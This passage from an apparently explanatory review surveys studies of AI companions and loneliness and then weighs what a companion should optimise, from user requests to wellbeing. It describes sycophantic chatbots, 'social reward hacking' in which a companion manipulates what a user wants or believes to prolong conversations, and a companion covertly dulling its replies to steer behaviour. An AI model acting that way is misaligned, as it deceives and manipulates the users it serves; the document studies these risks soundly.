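The researchers think the AI changed the standard by which people judged other people's company. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social life. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who is unhappy with their friends may also be quicker to feel that a chatbot understands them.

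Another possibility is that the AI had turned people against their friends by taking their side in quarrels. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with neutral AI. This makes it more plausible that criticism caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

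In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and then picked one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

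Many of these people may have known what they were choosing. Feeling understood has value in itself, and a person can want it without believing that it will solve anything. But a developer who recorded only which version people preferred would not know why they chose it, and might wrongly conclude that the agreeable version was the better adviser.

### Acting on advice

Acting on an assistant's advice takes some effort, so it might seem to show more trust in the assistant than a rating does. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also benefit from such advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships.

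Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 62% of people with the most severe problems. These figures are self-reported. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so discussing a problem added about 16 percentage points.

The advice had no lasting effect on wellbeing compared with the talk about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined wellbeing score, partly because talking about hobbies had cheered people up. This difference had gone by the follow-up. People were also no more likely to say that the advice had made them feel better when it was about a personal problem.

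The study shows how a developer could easily misread its own data as proof that advice worked. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than those who ignored it. But in the hobby group, those who followed the advice also did better, by 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated or in a better position to change things, whatever the suggestion is.

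Few people's wellbeing would change much in three weeks because of a single conversation with anyone, so the result is better evidence about what it means when people follow advice than about the value of regular support. Because the researchers also screened out potentially harmful replies, the study can't show that it is safe to follow whatever an AI says.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that coached people in physical activity, also found that attitudes and behaviour can respond differently to empathy. Participants kept exercising whether or not the chatbot was empathetic, but their intention to follow its suggestions and their confidence in their own ability improved more over time with the empathetic version. Each person used more than one version, so the effect of one may have carried over to the next.

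### Familiarity and personalisation

Users may like an assistant more because it knows about their lives, or just because they have got used to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separated these two explanations. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. One group's AI started afresh every day, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in.

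With each session, people felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and useful. This happened at about the same rate in all three groups, although people clearly noticed when the AI knew things about them. Repeated exposure therefore affected how people saw the AI more than personalisation did. A developer that added a memory feature and saw ratings rise for a week could easily credit the feature with an increase caused by familiarity.

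Personalisation had small effects in the other trials too. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, memory did not make the AI more engaging or improve participants' wellbeing. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the AI personal information raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalised advice also improved wellbeing slightly at the follow-up compared with unpersonalised advice, but not compared with the talk about hobbies.

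After the five days, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. People whose AI started afresh or remembered earlier conversations had also become less comfortable asking other people, but those whose AI worked from the survey had not. The researchers suggest that an AI with a file of facts seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to substitute it for a friend. This explanation is speculative. Because every group used an AI, some of the change could also come from spending five days answering questions about one's relationships.

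Ratings rose in this study, whereas Kirk and colleagues found in their longer trial that relationship-seeking versions of the AI lost their appeal. But people in that trial also warmed to the relationship-avoiding AI. The AI in Akbulut and colleagues' study may have been more like that version, because they instructed it not to escalate the emotional tone of conversations after it had done so in a pilot. Five days may also be too short for the novelty to wear off.

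### How far liking is a guide to benefit

In the two trials that lasted for weeks, the AI that people liked better neither improved their general wellbeing nor detectably reduced it. A high rating was therefore nearly uninformative about wellbeing, and for most participants it was not a sign of harm. The possible harms appeared in narrower outcomes, such as willingness to apologise or satisfaction with friends, which a question about general wellbeing may be too broad to detect.

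The wording and timing of a rating also matter. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful the AI was, rather than how enjoyable, the relationship-seeking versions lost their advantage, and this result stayed stable all month. But asking about helpfulness does not protect against an assistant that pleases people by agreeing with them, since people in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found sycophantic AI more helpful as well. Asking people why they prefer one version gives more information, and asking again after a month removes some of the effect of novelty.

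All of these findings come from people whom researchers assigned to use an AI. Many would never have chosen one for company and had little reason to rely on it. The people most likely to be helped or harmed, such as those who are housebound or who talk to a companion for three hours a night, are a small part of such a sample and hardly affect the average. The effects were mostly small, a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. They could still matter across hundreds of millions of users if they are real and last, but none of the trials gave participants an AI for more than four weeks, and a friendship can take much longer than that to lapse.

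Studies with fixed schedules also can't show the harm that research on older media suggests looking for, in which the companion gradually replaces evenings out. Ten minutes each weekday leaves plenty of time for friends. Researchers could see whether this happens by letting participants talk for as long as they like, but participants would then choose their own level of use, and the heaviest users might be people who were already lonely. A better design randomly assigns who gets a companion and lets them decide how much to use it. This can show the effect of having a companion, though not the effect of each extra hour of use.

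## How AI companions compare with human company and with no AI

A trial in which everyone talks to an AI can show which version people do better with, but not whether any version is better than a phone call, a crossword or an evening without AI. Researchers have tried all these comparisons, and the results depend heavily on the comparison. Companion AI does well compared with sitting alone with nothing to do, and less well compared with another person.

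### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or nobody

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with a friendly AI, and others did the same but thought it was a person. The rest chatted with a stranger, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

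| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1, not distinguishable from zero |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell about as much with the chatbot as with the stranger, but the groups were so small that one could still be much better than the other. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, although the results held when they put most of these people back in. The second row includes only the 37% who believed they were talking to a person, and they may have believed it because the conversation was going well.

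In a longer study, one group talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the daily questions about loneliness. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation. The gap between the two groups did not detectably widen over the week, so there was no evidence that this relief built up from day to day. Loneliness also declined gradually in the control group, perhaps because people took the daily questions as a sign of care. The study did not measure whether participants saw more or less of their friends.

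De Freitas and colleagues also tested why the conversations helped. They assigned 1,381 people to the companion, to an assistant instructed to be formal and impersonal, or to a limited chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change detectably with the limited chatbot. On a 100-point scale of *feeling heard*, the sense that someone has understood you and responded with care, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its competence did.

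People rated both how heard and how lonely they felt after the conversation, so those who had cheered up may have rated the chatbot's listening more generously. The comparison also doesn't show that specialist companions are better than ChatGPT, because ChatGPT doesn't normally have instructions to be cold.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) compared AI and human company over a longer period. The 296 participants were first-semester university students, so many were probably in a similar position to the man in the new city. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen first-year student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

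According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student were less lonely on the fifteenth day. The chatbot, Sam, did no better than keeping a journal at reducing loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after chatting with it. Stein and colleagues found the same combination when people wrote about a favourite media character. The amount of conversation doesn't explain the difference, since Gizmodo reports that students averaged about eight to ten messages with either partner.

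The result seems to conflict with other work by De Freitas's team. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, reports that the team found a companion relieved loneliness better than journaling did. Timing may explain the disagreement, because De Freitas's experiments measured loneliness right after a conversation. A student could feel less lonely after every chat with Sam and still be as lonely at the end of the two weeks as at the start.

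Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so receiving empathy can't fully explain the students' success. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back." Students were more likely to return empathy when texting a person. This fits the evidence Baumeister and Leary gathered on mutual concern.

A simpler explanation is that the students in this group were texting someone at their own university who might become a friend. The trial supports introducing lonely students to each other, but it doesn't show whether a human conversation would still have the advantage if the two could never meet in person.

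Students also have many potential friends around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. For a housebound person, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be writing in a journal.

### A companion or a word game

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no detectable difference in loneliness or social health between people assigned to chat with Replika and people assigned to another solitary activity, playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do their activity for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 of the 183 people recruited finished. The study measured social health with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

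With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is five times the improvement in wellbeing from giving up Facebook for four weeks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and after two. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 in the word-game group. By the end of the third week, the difference had disappeared. If Replika had been satisfying the need to belong, this wish should have weakened. The conversations may have reminded people of what they lacked, or made them keener to see their friends.

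People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report greater benefits to their social interactions and relationships, but their scores for social health were not detectably higher. Developers should therefore be cautious about treating users' testimonials as evidence that a companion has improved their social lives.

### Two weeks without AI

The trials above mostly gave a companion to people who had not asked for one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and half for one day, while a browser extension blocked more than thirty services.

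Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of the participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so these people were not looking for a companion. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
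| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14, not distinguishable from zero |
| Time spent working | −0.05, not distinguishable from zero |

The reduction in loneliness during the break would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Mood and broader wellbeing did not detectably change.

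Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces contact with people partly by answering questions that people would otherwise ask each other. Some participants used to ask relatives for recipes or brainstorm with colleagues. This matters for an assistant that tries to serve needs, because nothing in a request for a recipe suggests that the user needs company. If the man in the new city asks ChatGPT how long to cook lentils, he gets a good answer and doesn't ring his sister, and neither of them knows that they would otherwise have talked.

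Only 7.7% of participants' written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would normally have got from AI. Others described having more free time or being more present in conversations. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

The participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from technology to help them. But if they had only been reporting what they expected, their mood would probably have improved too. Dropout is a more serious concern. By the end, 14% of the two-week group had left the study, compared with 26% of the one-day group, and only 442 of the 625 answered the later survey. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but this can fail if people left for reasons connected to their loneliness.

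The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that OpenAI helped pay the experiment's participants but had no role in its design or analysis. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary AI use can slightly reduce contact with people, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone who relies on an AI companion for comfort had to give it up.

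### An app that suggests seeing people

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a companion app built to get users to do something after the conversation. In the audit of goodbyes, Flourish never tried to keep users from leaving. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel and then suggests an activity, such as taking a walk, writing in a journal or complimenting someone.

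The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or to a waiting list for six weeks. Students with the app used it an average of about three and a half days a week. By the end, they reported more positive emotion than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their sense of belonging had grown and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster than the control group's. Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure of psychological wellbeing, declined in the control group but held steady among app users. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative emotion did not detectably differ between the groups.

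Most of these gains only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, so some of the gains may be due to chance. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it, and also led the audit in which Flourish did best. However, researchers without ties to the company recruited the students and collected the data.

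The students on the waiting list had neither Sunnie nor any other activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of Sunnie from the effect of joining a wellbeing programme. A weekly email suggesting that students take a walk and compliment someone might have worked just as well.

Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment that gives better evidence that AI can lead people to each other. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Both groups used an AI, so the difference must come from what they used it for. The man in the new city might be more likely to call his old friend if his companion helped him work out how to begin.

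### Why lonely people use companions

Surveys of people who have chosen to use AI companions show less favorable results than most of the trials. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. The 11.8% who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than the other users. The gap was larger among people who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves.

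Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from AI (*reverse causation*), so these results don't show that it lowers wellbeing. In the same survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship.

The correlation between companion use and loneliness can be misleading. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Companions have no effect on anyone, but 40% of the lonely people use one, compared with 10% of the others.

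| Group | Lonely people | Other people | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 80 | 80 | 45 |
| Non-users | 120 | 720 | 34 |

The users are 11 points lonelier than everyone else, although the companions had no effect on their loneliness. If the companions had made every user 5 points less lonely, the users would still average 40 and look worse off than everyone else.

Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same people over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the second, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. But people who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with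 others had lower wellbeing.

The researchers see this as a sign that the chatbot displaces human contact. However, they measured current use, contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so people who already had little company may have kept talking to the chatbot. The estimated effect is also tiny. A one-standard-deviation rise in intensity of use went with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing through reduced contact.

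Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used a better design for finding out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use in turn predicted greater isolation at the next survey.

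This suggests a cycle like the one Sheldon and colleagues described for Facebook, but the full cycle appeared only when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Dunn argues that the broader measure captures something more stable, which a few months of chatbot use would be less likely to change.

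Even when chatbot use comes before an increase in loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose a man's friends drift away over a year. In April he feels a little isolated and starts talking to a chatbot, and by August he feels worse because two more friends have moved. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and relocations, but a friendship that slowly fades is harder to record in a survey.

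The evidence that loneliness leads people to use AI companions is stronger than the evidence that AI companions make people lonelier. Zhao and colleagues avoided reverse causation in their experiment by randomly choosing which participants gave up AI, but the participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

### Who gains and who loses

An average effect near zero could mean that companions do very little for anyone, or that they help some people and harm others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, looked for such differences among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. After accounting for other characteristics, they found that neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), a small social network and *problematic use* predicted greater loneliness, but longer sessions did not. Problematic use includes losing control over one's chatbot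 use and feeling bad when unable to use it.

They then sorted the users into seven groups. Two had similarly high levels of problematic use but differed greatly in loneliness. The "fulfilled dependent users", 18% of the sample, talked to chatbots a great deal but were less lonely than average and had adequate social lives. The "lonely moderate users", 14%, were very lonely and socialised little. The largest group, at 23%, had strong social networks, little loneliness and average use.

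These groups are useful descriptions, but they don't show who benefits from a companion. The survey questioned users only once, so the fulfilled users may have been doing well before they opened the app. The groups also overlap so much that a standard test of how well people fit their own group gave a score just below zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. A developer could not safely use the groups to decide which users to protect.

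Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that limiting hours would protect the right people. A cap of an hour a day would interrupt many fulfilled users and miss lonely people who talk for twenty minutes. Zhao and colleagues also found no detectable link in their experiment between how many minutes a day people normally spent on AI and how much the break reduced their loneliness. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, perhaps because they had got further out of the habit of asking other people.

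Evidence on the loneliest users conflicts. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research with severely lonely students in China, whose loneliness eased over one, three and five months of conversations with Replika. This would support the compensation hypothesis that people with little company gain the most. But in the first Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship with a chatbot made up for having few close friends and relatives. Having a small network was linked to lower wellbeing about as strongly among people who used the chatbot mainly for companionship as among those who didn't.

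Both results could be right, because the survey compared different people while the Chinese study followed students who had started talking to Replika. Dunn's advice in the Association for Psychological Science article depends on what else a person has. "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them," she says, but she warns against letting them replace better food.

### Whether good experiences with AI lead people away from each other

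A companion could also affect whom people turn to the next time they need support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that seeking support is *path-dependent*, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. For example, someone asks an AI to help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets a kind reply. They learn that AI is better at giving support than they thought, so they go back to it with the next problem. They also confide less in friends, who become harder to call after months without contact.

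The main evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial run with OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT by text or voice, about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They found no significant differences between the conditions in loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it.

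Participants also said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report that among those who had personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who had open-ended conversations, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal subjects, so getting used to ChatGPT in general doesn't explain the shift.

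The trial supports only the first step of the argument. It shows that personal conversations with AI made people more willing to have more of these conversations, but not that they then confided less in friends or found it harder to go back to doing so. The trial found no detectable difference in time spent with real people, which suggests that any such effect was small within the month. Shi and colleagues note that stated preferences may not match behaviour.

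A change in preference could also be reasonable if the person had previously underestimated AI. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than they had expected.

The correction is one-sided, though, because talking to his companion still teaches the man in the new city nothing about the chess club. People who try human company may want more of it. After the two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, the students who had texted each other were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had talked to Sam.

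## What a companion AI should optimise

A companion can do well on one measure but not on another. The students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood but ended the two weeks as lonely as the students who kept a journal. Whether Sam helped them depends on which result matters more, and researchers can't settle that with another trial.

The same question comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, behaviour, informed preferences and interests. A companion would treat the man in the new city quite differently depending on which of these it followed.

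### The request

The simplest target for a companion AI is the user's expressed request. But following requests word for word can go badly wrong, as in Gabriel's example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A more sensible companion follows the intention behind the words. If a user asks it to keep talking and then falls asleep, he probably doesn't want more messages.

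A companion that optimises for a user's expressed requests talks for as long as he likes and agrees that his old friend isn't worth keeping. The argument for this is that he knows far more about his life than the companion does, since he has known the friend for years and the companion has read a few paragraphs. He can also see what an obedient companion is doing and change his instructions if he doesn't like it.

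However, intentions can rest on mistakes and can harm other people. The man may want to drop the friend for ignoring him, not knowing that the friend is in hospital. He could ask the companion to challenge him, but most people never change the default tone, so a companion that waited for this request would usually keep agreeing.

A request for agreement also partly defeats its own purpose. If the companion would have agreed whatever the friend had done, its agreement is no evidence about the friend, and the man gets it without the second opinion that would have made it worth having.

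### Revealed preference

The companion could instead infer what the man prefers from what he does. People often say they want one thing and choose another, and a system can observe their choices without interrupting them to ask. If he says he wants to be challenged but closes the app whenever the companion challenges him, the companion would stop challenging him.

Many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result showing that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Behaviour alone can't even rule out the absurd possibility that a person is trying to get what they want least.

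A developer can narrow the possibilities by assuming, often reasonably, that people are fairly rational or that they make certain known mistakes. But a system that corrects for mistakes relies on a theory of what the person would choose without them, not just on behaviour. Gabriel adds that behaviour gives little guidance for rare but important situations. A year of chats about football wouldn't show how the man would want the companion to act if his mother died.

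### What a better-informed self would want

The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential version of reflective preference in two 1986 papers. In his account, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and reasoned without error.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make his stomach worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which would also ease his homesickness.

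The definition uses "want" twice because a fully informed version of a person may want the actual person to do something that the informed version has no reason to do. A fully informed version of the man in the new city would have no reason to ring his friend and ask why the friend has gone quiet, since he would already know, but he might very much want the actual man to ring.

A companion with this target would treat the man's request as a starting point and consider what he would ask for if he knew more, such as how he will feel in March if he spends every evening at home. This is attractive because it corrects his mistakes without replacing his values. Railton thought that something couldn't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to them even when they were rational and well informed. If the man still wouldn't care about chess or new friends after learning everything relevant, the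 companion would have no reason to recommend them.

This can also lead to troubling conclusions because, as Gabriel notes, on David Hume's view of reason a person could be fully informed, reason perfectly and still want to harm themselves. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. To compare the life of a hermit with that of a sociable host, someone would have to know what each is like for a person suited to it, and perhaps nobody could hold both points of view at once.

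The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden went further in 2016 and criticised what they called preference purification. This is the assumption that each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which can be discovered by removing the effects of our mistakes. They saw no psychological evidence for such an agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. A perfect reasoner could make both choices, simply because they feel more like eating whatever is in front of them, though economists might call one of the choices an error.

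If they are right, a man who wants to keep talking at midnight and wishes at breakfast that he had gone to bed may have no true preference between staying up and going to bed. The model of a reflective and an impulsive self gives priority to his morning preference, and that priority needs some justification besides the claim that the morning self is more real.

Their criticism is convincing against the idea that everyone already has a complete set of true preferences, but it is weaker against more modest claims. If the man is about to cut off a friend for ignoring him, and the friend is in hospital, he would want to know. We can see this without a theory of his inner self. He can also decide in advance which of his moods should prevail, for example by asking the companion at breakfast to stop at eleven that night. The companion can then follow that request instead of guessing at his deeper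 wishes.

### Needs, and whether they outrank wants

Needs seem to have more authority than wants, but philosophers disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a challenge from Brian Barry, who held that every statement about a need is incomplete until it says what the thing is needed for, and that only this goal matters. If Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, what matters is avoiding sunburn.

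David Wiggins argued that some needs are *categorical*, meaning that the purpose, avoiding harm, is already part of the idea. A baby needs a clean nappy, and nobody has to add what for. A man needs a chess set only if he wants to play chess, but if people need company, he will be worse off without it whatever he wants. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds Wiggins's analysis inadequate and defines a need by how a person's expected quality of life depends on the thing needed. Colton counts a friend, a toothbrush and rent money among the needs that matter.

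Wiggins also asked how *substitutable* a need is, meaning whether something quite different could meet it if we relaxed our standard of harm a little. This question is useful for companion AI because people who agree that everyone needs company can still disagree about whether it has to come from other people.

In *Necessity and Desire* (1984), Harry Frankfurt defended the principle that meeting one person's need should generally come before giving another person something they merely want. An unmet need causes harm, while an unmet want may only mean missing a benefit. Applying this to a companion AI takes a further step, because the need and the want belong to the same person. A principle that protects whichever of two people would be harmed could then become a reason to overrule the user.

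The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by James Griffin that shows why this step is doubtful. A group of scholars could have either exercise equipment, which would meet their need for health, or a library extension, which they would prefer. Insisting on the equipment would be odd. The man in the new city might likewise prefer a solitary project to a busy social life, knowing what he will give up.

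Defenders of needs can accept this example and still give needs some priority. A serious need can outrank a passing wish without outranking a project that gives someone's life meaning. Whether the need is currently unmet also matters. Everyone needs sleep, but nobody has to find a bed for someone who has just woken up. If the man plays football on Thursdays and likes his colleagues, his general need for company is no reason to interrupt a chat about the match.

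Psychologists have a more specific list. According to *self-determination theory*, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (making choices that are their own), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, apply this list to AI. By *socioaffective alignment* they mean fitting an AI system to a person's goals while taking into account how the two influence each other over time. They describe a dilemma for each need:

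- For competence, immediate help can conflict with growth. If the companion writes all the man's messages to his friend, he never gets better at awkward conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could sometimes add friction, which here might mean asking him to write the first draft.
- For autonomy, help with a decision can turn into control over it. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so a trusted companion can easily have too much influence.
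- For relatedness, comfort from the AI can conflict with closeness to people. The companion may ease his loneliness while making him less patient with friends who disagree with him or are sometimes busy.

They also call one way a system could exploit these needs *social reward hacking*. In AI safety, *reward hacking* means scoring well by a route the designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, the system uses social cues to change what a user wants or believes, so that it gets short-term rewards while harming the user's wellbeing. A companion would be doing this if it prolonged conversations by hinting that nobody else understands the man.

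Listing three needs prevents a developer from treating human contact as the only thing that matters. If the companion nags a user into joining a club, the user may gain relatedness but lose autonomy. But the list doesn't include a way to weigh one need against another, so a developer can't use it to decide how much nagging is justified to help someone make a friend.

### Wellbeing as the target

Perhaps needs, preferences and requests matter only because they affect wellbeing. We want the man to have friends because we expect his life to go better with them. Wellbeing also includes things that a list of needs leaves out. Idle talk about football before bed may meet no need and still be one of the nicer parts of his day.

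A companion with this target would weigh the pleasure of another hour's talk against the lost sleep and the call he didn't make. How it should weigh them depends partly on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, and he enjoys talking to the companion more than anything else he could do, he should keep talking. If it includes friendship, a pleasant conversation with nobody at the other end may count for less, however much it feels like friendship.

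Gabriel thinks accounts of wellbeing disagree less than they seem to, since most include health, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. This overlap may be enough to rule out a companion that ruins a user's sleep and turns them against everyone they know, but it helps less in choosing between an hour of talk and an hour of sleep on an ordinary night.

A more practical worry is that no companion can calculate how each reply will affect someone's life. If a developer trained it to raise users' scores on a wellbeing questionnaire, it might learn to influence their answers without improving their wellbeing. The best answer to this worry distinguishes the standard by which we judge conduct from the procedure a person or system follows. We judge doctors partly by whether their patients get better, but during an appointment we want them to answer questions, follow good practice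 and ask for consent. Similarly, a developer could judge a companion by how its users are doing after a year without having it calculate their wellbeing in every conversation.

Even then, more is at stake than the man's wellbeing. As Gabriel points out, something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it. If the companion cheered the man up by calling his friend a parasite, the friend would still have grounds for complaint.

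### The case against looking behind the request

Every target other than the user's request lets the companion act on its own view of what would be good for the user. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that other people may warn an adult, reason with him or plead with him, but may not force him to do something for his own good. Mill made an exception for someone about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

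Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he defended *soft paternalism* and rejected *hard paternalism*. Soft paternalism allows interference with a dangerous choice only when the choice isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is confused or misinformed, or when brief interference is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows overriding fully voluntary choices.

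Both were writing mainly about force and the law, and a companion can't force the man to do anything. Asking whether he has tried calling the friend is at most the sort of reasoning and pleading that Mill allowed. Their arguments apply more strongly to hidden steering. Suppose the companion made its replies a little duller after ten so that he would go to bed. He couldn't object or explain that he works nights, because he wouldn't know it was happening.

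Users of companions have made a similar case for themselves. In *Anthropic Just Surveyed ~81,000 People About AI*, FLARE Collective (2026) speaks for people who have relationships with AI and describes their use as an informed choice. It cites Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users, in which people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. In its own survey of 60 people, 95% wanted fewer guardrails, but 78% also preferred a companion free to challenge them over one that performs for them.

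Sixty people who answer an advocacy group's survey don't represent users in general, and people can worry about dependence without knowing whether they are dependent. Still, these answers count against the idea that users need protection because they haven't thought about the risks. Nobody has measured the long-term effects, so neither users nor developers can be well informed about them. Users' ignorance therefore doesn't give a developer's guess more authority than a user's.

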